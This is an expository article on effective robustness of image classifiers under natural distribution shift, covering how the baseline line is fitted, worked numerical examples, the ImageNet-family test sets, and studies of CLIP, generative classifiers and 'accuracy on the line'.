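# Effective robustness against distribution shift: how it is measured, and what happens when models are trained on different data

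## What distribution shift is and how it is tested

Effective robustness measures how much more accurate a machine-learning model is on data unlike its training data than its accuracy on ordinary test data would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They applied it to image classifiers, which assign each image one label, such as "goldfish" or "rocking chair", from a fixed list.

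A classifier learns from a training set of labelled images. The process that yielded those images (the websites, the search terms, the years, the instructions to the people who checked the labels) could have yielded many others, and the training distribution is the probability distribution over labelled images that this process defines. Nobody can measure accuracy on the whole of it. Researchers therefore hold some images back, train the model without them, and count how many of them the model labels correctly. Accuracy on this held-out test set stands in for accuracy on all future images from the same distribution, an assumption on which nearly all empirical work in machine learning rests, according to Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

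A held-out set of this kind is called an in-distribution (ID) test set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set uses the same task but takes its images from a different distribution, and the difference between the two distributions is called the distribution shift. Whether a test set is ID or OOD depends on the model's training data. The test images of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, are ID for a classifier trained on ImageNet and, strictly speaking, OOD for a classifier trained on anything else.

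### Natural and synthetic shift

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to make them harder. ImageNet-C is a common synthetic test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes it as the ImageNet validation images altered by 19 kinds of corruption, spanning noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruption, each at five strengths. Adversarial examples are also synthetic, because an algorithm computes tiny pixel changes that make a model err.

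Synthetic shifts are easy to create, and the experimenter knows exactly what has changed. But Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Work on effective robustness has since concentrated on natural shifts.

### The test sets

ImageNet's makers collected photographs through image search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, then had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk select the ones that matched a given class (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). The commonly used version has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. CIFAR-10 is a much smaller benchmark of tiny images in ten classes.

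Some later test sets contain kinds of image that ImageNet largely excludes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch consist of these excluded kinds of image. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced ImageNet-R, gives practical reasons for covering only 200 classes: artistic strawberries are easier to find than artistic radiators, and with all 1,000 classes an annotator would have to tell a rendition of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier.

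| Test set | Size | How its makers produced it |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 validation images, 1,000 classes | Web photographs that crowd workers matched to classes |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes | New Flickr photographs, with ImageNet's procedure repeated as closely as possible |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions, mostly from Flickr searches |
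| ImageNet-Sketch | Over 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | Black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes |
| ObjectNet | 113 classes in common with ImageNet | Crowd-sourced photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | 200 classes | Web images, kept only if a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified them |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 classes, 32 × 32 pixels | Pictures from the larger Tiny Images collection, with labels by paid students |
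| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 images, 10 classes | New pictures from Tiny Images, with CIFAR-10's procedure repeated |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 10 classes | A second set of new pictures from Tiny Images |
| CINIC-10 | 10 classes | CIFAR-10 pictures together with ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same size |

ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1 were designed to keep any shift as small as possible. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues took Flickr photographs from roughly the same upload period as ImageNet's, reused the original labelling instructions, and had at least ten crowd workers judge each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who accept it as an example of its class. For each class, the researchers estimated the distribution of selection frequencies among ImageNet's images and picked ten new images to match it. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and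 0.8, four of the ten new ones had to come from that range. Models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

Accuracy is very sensitive to this filtering step. With the matched selection, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original ImageNet figure. When Recht and colleagues instead took the ten images per class that workers had accepted most often, it was 2.1 points above that figure.

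### Training data and CLIP

An ImageNet-trained model learns from images that each have one checked class label. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, learns from images paired with whatever text accompanied them on the web. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), the original version used 400 million such pairs. Web text describes an image less precisely than a class label does. For example, one ImageNet photograph of a payphone was titled "A Phone Call at Night" on Flickr.

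To know what data a CLIP model has learned from, researchers train their own on open collections. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used two, YFCC-15M and LAION-15M, in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. YFCC-15M is a subset of YFCC-100M, a collection of Creative Commons images with captions and tags. LAION-15M is a random sample of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs filtered with a CLIP model. Below, "web-trained models" means models trained on image-text pairs like these.

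CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. They are trained on batches of N matching image-text pairs. For each batch, the program computes the similarity of every image vector to every text vector, then adjusts both networks to make the N true pairs more similar and the mismatched pairs less similar. This objective is called the contrastive loss. Shi and colleagues used a batch size of 2,048, so each image had one right caption and 2,047 wrong ones.

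A model trained in this way can classify images without ever having trained on the labelled dataset, which is why the procedure has the name zero-shot classification. The experimenter writes a sentence for every class, for example "A photo of a goldfish", and computes its text vector. The prediction for an image x is then

predicted class = the class c whose sentence vector is most similar to the image vector of x.

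CLIP is a training method that can be used with different datasets. Shi and colleagues also trained CLIP models on ImageNet, with captions they made by filling class names into that same template, so the method and the data can be varied separately. This distinction matters when asking where the large robustness gains reported for CLIP come from.

### Putting test sets on the same classes

ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and choosing among fewer classes is easier. Comparing accuracy on ImageNet-R with accuracy on all of ImageNet would therefore mix the effect of the distribution shift with the effect of having fewer classes. Class subsampling avoids this by computing accuracy only on the classes that appear in every test set being compared. Shi and colleagues point out that, despite its name, the procedure is not random.

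Evaluators must also choose which answers a model may give. For ImageNet-R, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* restricts predictions to the 200 classes in the set, so a model cannot err by predicting one of ImageNet's other 800. The classes in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 differ in kind as well as number, so Shi and colleagues map a subset of ImageNet's classes onto CIFAR-10's ten to compare the two. Because of such choices, the "ImageNet accuracy" in a robustness plot may differ from the published figure for the same model.

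### Whether a drop is the model's failure

A lower score on new images could have several causes. Recht and colleagues split it into three parts:

drop in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap arises if years of tuning against one test set have inflated the scores on it. The distribution gap is the effect of the shift. Sampling error comes from the chance selection of images for the set. With 10,000 images, it is about one point either way at 95% confidence, far too little to explain a drop of 11 points. Tuning is also a poor explanation, because it should inflate the scores of later models most, but later models lost less than earlier ones. This check would not detect inflation that was equal for all models. That leaves the distribution gap, which may exist simply because the new images are harder for anybody.

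Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, compared people with models on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Five labellers studied ImageNet's class list and then each labelled 1,000 images from each dataset, shuffled together. Many photographs show more than one class, such as a desk with a screen and a mouse, so an answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image. Each person's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was within one percentage point of their accuracy on ImageNet. Under the same scoring, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and that of the best model tested, which had trained on a billion Instagram images, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

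The human scores come from only five labellers, all of whom co-wrote the paper. Three had reviewed labels for the evaluation images earlier, then avoided the data for six months. The other two had never seen the images and did about as well as the others. Shankar and colleagues report that these two scored 95.7% and 97.3% on ImageNet, and 94.8% and 96.5% on ImageNet-V2. With samples of 1,000 images, each human score is uncertain by one to two points, so a small human drop is possible, but one as large as the models' is unlikely.

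Engstrom and colleagues attribute much of the models' accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 to how the dataset was built. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is noisy, and raw Flickr candidates are generally less clear than ImageNet images, which have already been filtered. A measured frequency of 0.75 is therefore probably an overestimate for a Flickr candidate and an underestimate for an ImageNet image, so matching the two on this measurement makes the new set slightly harder. When they had 40 workers judge each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. After correction, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

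Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 to scoring that accepts only one label per image. By their count, 48% of ImageNet-V2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% in ImageNet. When they counted any valid label as correct, the gap for their 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points. However, the extra labels for the two test sets came from separate annotation projects, and more generous labelling of ImageNet-V2 would narrow the gap by itself. Shankar and colleagues had the same people review both sets and still found drops of 5 to 8 points.

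The figure of 11 to 14 points thus probably overstates what is wrong with the models, though this does not mean that nothing is wrong. Engstrom and colleagues explain why the new images are harder for crowd workers, but the extra difficulty lowers the models' accuracy while barely affecting a trained person's. The evidence is less direct for the other natural shifts. Taori and colleagues rely on thorough human review of the labels, which shows that correct answers exist but does not measure how often a person would find them.

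### Why neither raw number measures robustness

Ranking models by their accuracy on the OOD test set can be misleading, because a model can rank higher just by starting from a higher accuracy on the standard test set. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the OOD test set, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the OOD test set, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points while the first model's dropped by 5, so Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

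The size of the drop can give the intended result for a particular pair of models, but it fails as a general measure of robustness because the usual drop varies with ID accuracy. In the replication of CIFAR-10 by Recht and colleagues, a method older than modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, a loss of 12.5 points, while the best network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, a loss of 2.9. Most models in between followed the same trend, so a more accurate model's smaller drop is largely expected. On ImageNet, models with very different accuracies had nearly equal drops. The best network lost 10.7 points from 82.9%, about an eighth of its correct answers, while an older method lost 11.0 points from 35.1%, almost a third. A program that assigned the 1,000 labels at random would score 0.1% on both test sets and show no drop.

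Effective robustness is a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy minus the usual OOD accuracy of models with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% ID to 75% OOD, and another falls from 90% to 76%. If models with 80% ID accuracy usually get 75% OOD, the first model's effective robustness is zero. If models with 90% ID accuracy usually get 70% OOD, the second model's effective robustness is 6 percentage points, even though it lost more accuracy than the first.

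## How effective robustness is computed from one test set

Computing effective robustness requires an estimate of the usual OOD accuracy at each level of ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues get this estimate by plotting a collection of ordinary models, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, and fitting a line through the points. A model's effective robustness is positive if it lies above the line and negative if it lies below. The procedure is called a single-ID evaluation when it predicts OOD accuracy from accuracy on one ID test set, normally ImageNet.

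### Fitting the baseline

The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose the baseline models. Taori and colleagues use 78 "standard" models, from AlexNet (2012) to EfficientNet (2019). All of them learned only from the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set, and none had a design aimed at robustness.
2. Measure the ID and OOD accuracy of each baseline model on the same classes, and convert both to logits: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).
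3. Fit a straight line to the converted accuracies: logit(OOD accuracy) ≈ w · logit(ID accuracy) + b. The slope w and the intercept b are the two numbers that the fit supplies.
4. For the model under evaluation, insert its ID accuracy x into the line and convert the result back to an accuracy: β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).
5. Subtract this prediction from the model's actual OOD accuracy: ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_id(f)).

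The function β is the baseline function, and ρ(f) is the effective robustness of model f. The restriction in step 1 matters because if the baseline included specially treated models, or models with extra training data, its predictions would already reflect part of their advantage, and ρ would understate it.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% accuracy gives four right answers for each wrong one, so its odds are 4 and its logit is ln 4, about 1.39. A straight line fitted to raw percentages can predict an accuracy above 100%. A five-point gain is also the same size anywhere on the raw scale, although moving from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors. On the logit scale, that move is as large as one from 50% to 68%. Taori and colleagues chose the logit because it produced the best linear fits among the transformations they tried. *Accuracy on the Line*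 (2021) used the probit, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution, and found precise linear trends on several other datasets and shifts. These trends are why a line can serve as a baseline.

The same baseline can be written in odds:

OOD odds = e^b × (ID odds)^w.

If w is 1, the shift multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, e^b. If w is below 1, more accurate models lose a larger share of their odds.

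Each OOD test set needs its own w and b. Taori and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of each line by bootstrapping. They randomly sample models from the baseline collection with replacement, refit the line, and repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of these lines gives a 95% confidence region, which reflects the choice of baseline models. A separate interval around each point reflects the limited number of test images. The code and data are public in the repository *imagenet testbed*, so other researchers can add new models to the same plot.

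### A worked example

Suppose a fit produced w = 0.9 and b = −0.5 (invented values). Model A has 76% ID accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy.

- logit(0.76) = ln(0.76 / 0.24) = 1.153
- 0.9 × 1.153 − 0.5 = 0.537
- expit(0.537) = 0.631

The baseline function predicts 63.1% OOD accuracy, so model A's effective robustness is 70 − 63.1 = +6.9 percentage points. An ordinary model would need about 81.7% ID accuracy to reach 70% on the OOD test set.

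Model B has 85% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy. The logit of 0.85 is 1.735, which the line maps to 1.061, which corresponds to a predicted OOD accuracy of 74.3%. Model B's effective robustness is therefore only +0.7 points. Its OOD accuracy is higher than model A's, but nearly all of it is predicted by its ID accuracy.

Small effective robustness values are sensitive to the fit. If b is −0.4 instead of −0.5, the prediction for model A rises to 65.4% and its effective robustness falls to +4.6. The prediction for model B rises to 76.2%, and its effective robustness changes from positive to negative, at −1.2.

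### Why scores at different accuracies are hard to compare

The line is fitted on the logit scale, but effective robustness is measured in percentage points, and the number of points that a given logit difference represents depends on the predicted accuracy. If a training method raises every model 0.3 logits above the line, a model with a predicted OOD accuracy of 63.1% reaches 69.8%, a gain of 6.7 points, while a model with a prediction of 95% reaches 96.2%, a gain of 1.2 points. A model with a prediction of 95% cannot have an effective robustness above 5 points, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

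Ranking models by ρ therefore favours those whose predicted accuracy is near the middle of the scale, and comparisons are safest among models with similar ID accuracy. Measuring distances in logits avoids the compression near 100% accuracy (model A lies 0.31 logits above the line and model B 0.04), but few readers can picture how large a logit is.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses a simpler measure, OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. It also calls this ratio effective robustness, and reports how far it can depart from ρ. Its experiments train small image classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes while having them copy the internal attention patterns of another network. Across fifteen such runs, the ratio rose with longer training (a correlation of +0.978), while robustness measured as a distance from a fitted line fell (correlations between −0.56 and −0.85, depending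 on which models made up the baseline).

Both results can be true because the ratio usually rises with ID accuracy, even for models exactly on the line. In the invented example, an ordinary model with 76% ID accuracy has a ratio of 0.83, and one with 85% has a ratio of 0.87, although both have an effective robustness of zero. In Ponnock's runs, longer training raised OOD accuracy, but by less than the line predicts from the rise in ID accuracy. That line is fitted to at most 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, which Ponnock considers too few and too close together to determine a baseline properly. The paper's main comparisons avoid this problem by matching models at equal or nearly equal ID accuracy, where the ratio and the distance from the line rank models in the same order.

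### Relative robustness

A high ρ does not by itself make a training method useful. The method could lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line, if OOD accuracy fell by less than the baseline function predicted. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. For a model f and a version f′ of it that has received the intervention,

τ(f′) = acc_ood(f′) − acc_ood(f).

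Since every OOD accuracy is the sum of a prediction and an effective robustness, τ splits into two parts:

τ(f′) = [β(acc_id(f′)) − β(acc_id(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)].

The first bracket is the change in OOD accuracy that follows from the change in ID accuracy. The second is the change in effective robustness.

An ordinary model on the invented baseline has 76% ID and 63.1% OOD accuracy. An intervention changes these to 65% and 58%. The baseline function predicts 51.4% OOD accuracy for a model with 65% ID accuracy, so the treated model's effective robustness ρ is +6.6 points. But its OOD accuracy is 5.1 points lower than before, so τ is −5.1. The drop in ID accuracy alone would have lowered OOD accuracy by 11.7 points, and the intervention offset only 6.6 of them. If the original model is instead replaced with a larger ordinary network that has 85% ID and 74.3% OOD accuracy, τ is +11.2 and ρ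 is zero. The larger network is more accurate on shifted data, but only by as much as the baseline predicts from its higher ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues want a useful robustness intervention to have both ρ and τ above zero.

Taori and colleagues take both accuracies from the same test set for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, which consist of short runs of video frames that look alike to people. Each run has one anchor frame. They use accuracy on the anchor frames in place of ID accuracy, although these frames come from videos rather than ImageNet's photographs. For the shifted accuracy, a model gets credit only if it correctly labels the anchor and every similar neighbouring frame, of which there are up to 20. They call this a consistency shift.

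Adversarially trained models have high effective robustness across nearly identical video frames, as one might expect from their training on adversarial examples. It averages +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Relative robustness compares a model with an untreated version of the same network, and Taori and colleagues compute it for variants of ResNet-50. It averages −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7, close to no change, on YTBB-Robust. The +6.7 and −8.5 averages cover different groups of models, but the two measures still disagree on ImageNet-Vid-Robust for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 variants alone, whose effective robustness averages +4.3. Adversarial training made these networks more consistent than their anchor-frame accuracy predicted, but the plain ResNet-50 still classified more of the frame sets correctly.

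### What the 2020 study found

The 204 models fall into three groups: the 78 standard models, 86 with an explicit robustness intervention, and 30 trained on much more data than the ImageNet training set. The published group sizes add up to 194, not 204. Most of the 213 test conditions are synthetic, mainly corruptions at several strengths. The natural ones include ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the video sets, whose anchor frames are also used as a separate OOD test set.

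A value of ρ is more meaningful when the standard models follow the line closely. The usual measure of this fit is r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy, on the logit scale, that the line accounts for. It rounds to 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 and is 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95 for the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for those of YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues attribute the looser fit on YTBB-Robust to categories that match ImageNet's poorly, and note that the video sets are small, with 2,530 images in YTBB-Robust and 1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

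Standard models scatter slightly around the fitted line even when r² rounds to 1.00. On ImageNet-V2, the effective robustness of the standard models in the published list ranges from about −0.9 to +1.0 points. A plain ResNet-50 scores −0.77, and GoogLeNet, an older network with no robustness treatment or extra data, scores +1.01. A score of one point on this test set is therefore within the range of standard models.

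**Robustness interventions.** Most interventions stay in that range on ImageNet-V2. ResNet-50 scores −0.53 with AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of each image, and −1.10 with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. Most of the larger positive scores come with a large drop in ID accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on motion-blurred images has an effective robustness of +1.49, but its ImageNet accuracy is 67.5%, compared with 76.1% for the plain network. That drop lowers its expected ImageNet-V2 accuracy by far more than 1.49 points, so it still does worse on ImageNet-V2 than the plain network.

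Some interventions help on one shift but not on another. Training ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave an effective robustness of +5.4 and a relative robustness of +6.3 on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames, where the line fits worst, but the same model scored −0.21 on ImageNet-V2.

Results were better on ImageNet-R, the test set of paintings, toys and other renditions. A ResNeXt-101 network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network, reached an effective robustness of +11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached +22.7, with a relative robustness of +5.7, so it was robust by both measures. Taori and colleagues concluded that current interventions offer little or no improvement on natural shifts, which fits the results on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet much better than those on ImageNet-R.

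Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main positive outliers on the dataset shifts were trained on much more data. The gains on ImageNet-V2 are small, and several models trained on extra data show no gain.

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | About 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x32d) | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.5 |
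| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | JFT-300M, 300 million images held by Google | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| BiT-M R101x3 | ImageNet's larger version, about 21,000 classes | 84.8% | −1.35 |

The effect does not track the amount of data. EfficientNet-L2 and ResNet-101 both used JFT-300M, which has about 300 times as many images as the standard training set, but only EfficientNet-L2 ended above the line. All five BiT-M models in the list have negative scores. The best score, +2.1, belongs to a ResNet-152 that is about two points less accurate on ImageNet than the standard ResNet-152 in the testbed, so the higher score need not mean that it classifies more ImageNet-V2 images correctly. EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model, was expected to drop 8.6 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 but dropped 7.5, so the extra data removed about an eighth of the gap. Taori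 and colleagues also trained models on subsets of ImageNet to see whether the quantity of data alone moves a model off the line, and on ImageNet-V2 it did not.

Gains on ImageNet-R are much larger, up to +29.1 points. Taori and colleagues caution that the billion Instagram images may include drawings, toys and tattoos like those in ImageNet-R, but they could not tell how many.

Taori and colleagues measured how well synthetic robustness predicts robustness to natural shifts by correlating it with effective robustness among the models outside the standard group. On ImageNet-V2, the correlation was 0.24 for robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 for robustness to adversarial attacks. On ObjectNet, the correlations were −0.01 and −0.26.

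The video sets are an exception. Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.61 with effective robustness on the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. On the consistency version of the same test, accuracy under adversarial attack had a correlation of 0.84 with effective robustness, which fits the high effective robustness of adversarially trained models there. A single corruption can also be a better predictor than an average over many. Accuracy on images with altered brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the highest of any synthetic test. But training on such images did not produce effective robustness. A ResNet-50 trained on them scored −0.28, close to the −0.36 of a network that Taori and colleagues trained themselves without a robustness intervention.

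Ignoring ID accuracy can make a synthetic test look far more informative than it is. Gu and colleagues had found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues used effective robustness instead and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. They suggest that more accurate models do better on both tests, which creates a correlation even if neither kind of robustness leads to the other. One of their models, trained on images with altered colour saturation, supports this explanation. Its accuracy fell by only 1% under such alterations, compared with 12% for a model without that training, but on video the drops were similar, at 18% and 19%. Differences in how the video data was prepared may also explain some of the gap between the two studies' correlations.

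### The bend in the ImageNet-A plot

A straight baseline does not fit the results on ImageNet-A because the dataset includes only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 get close to 0.5% of these pictures right, the same as random guessing among 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call this sharp bend a "knee".

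A single line fit to all the points would run too high near the bend and too low at the ends. Models about as accurate as ResNet-50 would appear to lack robustness, and the best models would appear robust, only because a straight line doesn't fit the data. Taori and colleagues instead fit one line below ResNet-50's accuracy and another above it, and measure each model's ρ from the line for its accuracy range. Measured this way, the robustness interventions have little effect on ImageNet-A.

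The steep climb above the bend also means that ImageNet-A was difficult mainly for networks like the one used to select its images. On ImageNet-V2 the initial drop is much smaller, but later models have reduced it only slowly.

The repair depends on knowing where the bend is and why it is there. In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of the paper, one reviewer asks what a user should do if a future dataset does not follow the line, and whether a piecewise model would then be right, but could not find an answer in the paper. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that other shifts may follow other trends, or may depend on properties such as the model's architecture, but they give no rule for choosing the baseline's shape. Because an effective robustness score on a new test set depends on how well the baseline fits, a reader needs to see the plot, or at least the fit quality, before giving weight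 to the score.

### A use with shared training data: generative classifiers

The calculation is most reliable when all the models were trained on the same data, because one held-out test set is then in-distribution for all of them. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) meet this condition in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* by training every model from scratch on the same dataset. They test whether a different way of classifying can raise a model above the line.

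An ordinary, discriminative classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative classifier estimates p(x | y), how likely the input is given the label, and applies Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. For images, Li and colleagues use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They add noise to the test image, have the model remove it once for each possible class, and choose the class with the smallest error. For text, a language model computes the probability of the whole passage under each label.

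The argument for expecting generative classifiers to be robust is that they should rely less on shortcuts. In the CelebA task, a classifier decides whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, and the dataset has very few blond men. A discriminative classifier can label most training images correctly by using gender as a clue, and once it does so confidently, further training does little to make it learn about hair. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the hair.

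Li and colleagues compare the two kinds of classifier on five benchmarks. For Camelyon17, the shifted accuracy is accuracy on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training set. For the other four, it is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model is least accurate. In FMoW, a satellite image benchmark, the worst group comes from a later period than the training data.

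| Benchmark | Standard discriminative classifier, ID / shifted accuracy | Generative classifier, ID / shifted accuracy | Generative classifiers relative to the discriminative trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% | On it |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% | On it |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% | Above it |
| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% | Above it |
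| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% | Possibly above it, with noisy results |

On Waterbirds, the generative classifier gains 47 points of worst-group accuracy, by far the largest improvement in the table, but shows no effective robustness. Its ID accuracy is also higher, and the trend among discriminative models predicts about the same worst-group accuracy at that level. On CelebA, it gains 19 points with slightly lower ID accuracy, so the trend cannot explain the gain. Effective robustness measures only whether a method changes the relation between ID and worst-group accuracy, so a user who needs a classifier for Waterbirds images would still pick the generative one.

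The evidence for such a change is moderate. Li and colleagues judge it from plots of ID against shifted accuracy and report no values of ρ. Each discriminative point in these plots is a separate training run, but the diffusion points are successive checkpoints of a single run, so their agreement is weak evidence of how another run would turn out. On CelebA, a discriminative method that rebalances the classes reaches 68.9% worst-group accuracy with 94.1% ID accuracy, close to the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy of 69.4%. Li and colleagues also call theirs the first algorithmic approach to show effective robustness. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results on ImageNet-R, where an adversarially trained model with no extra data had positive effective and relative robustness.

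## Why accuracies on two test sets fall on a line, and when they do not

Effective robustness has a clear meaning only if ordinary models with the same ID accuracy also have nearly the same OOD accuracy. On many pairs of test sets, hundreds of different models fall almost exactly on one line, well below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line", after the title of the 2021 study that tested it most widely. Classical theory does not predict it, because the theory only bounds the gap between a model's two accuracies by a measure of distance between the two distributions, and allows any OOD accuracy within that bound.

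### From dataset replications to a general pattern

Recht and colleagues first saw the line when they replicated CIFAR-10, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They also offered a simple illustration of how it could arise. Suppose both test sets mix the same "easy" and "hard" images in different proportions. If a model's accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of its accuracy on the easy ones, both test accuracies are linear functions of a single number, and therefore of each other. As an invented case, let every model label all easy images correctly, and let 10% of the old images and 20% of the new ones be hard. A model that gets half of the hard images right then scores 95% and 90%, one that gets 80% of them right scores 98% and 96%, and in general

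new accuracy = 2 × old accuracy − 1.

This model predicts a straight line on raw percentages, but real results are straighter after a probit or logit transformation. In their 2019 ImageNet replication, Recht and colleagues refined the model by replacing the two kinds of image with a continuous scale of hardness, normally distributed in each test set, and giving every classifier a single level of skill. This version yields straight lines on the probit scale. But as Miller and colleagues object in *Accuracy on the Line*, it is unclear what "hardness" corresponds to in real images, and neither version predicts which test sets will show a line.

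Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations to find out how widely the pattern holds. The table gives r² for each pair of test sets, on the probit scale.

| Training and ID test data | OOD test data | r² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another small-image benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
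| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | The worst-scoring world region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects whose position and orientation the model estimates | The same objects on unfamiliar background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
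| iWildCam wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The trends in the two iWildCam rows are much weaker than the rest, although the paper lists them among its precise trends. Part of the scatter is measurement error, because the score is an average over 182 categories, nearly all of them animal species, and many species have ten or fewer test images.

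### What moves models along the line

On CIFAR-10, methods as different as nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, linear regression on raw pixels and modern networks fall on the same line. This is reassuring, because a line that held for only one family of networks would be a poor baseline for any other. Taori and colleagues had already found that ImageNet networks from AlexNet to EfficientNet share a line.

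Miller and colleagues then varied one thing at a time in linear regression on pixels, a classifier on random image features, and ResNets. They changed the size of the models, the learning rate and the strength of regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple). They tested ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data, and they also trained models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. All these changes raised or lowered both accuracies together, and on CIFAR-10.2 the models stayed on the original line with an r² of 0.99. The same was true on CINIC-10, artificial fog and the satellite images. Taori and colleagues had also found that training on part of ImageNet does not move a model off the line for ImageNet-V2.

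Random subsampling changes the amount of training data but not its distribution, so these experiments do not show what happens when the data comes from a different source. Pretraining on another dataset does move some models off the line.

The linear pattern is also less reliable at low accuracy. Simple classifiers with poor ImageNet scores fall fairly near the line for ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but farther from it for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

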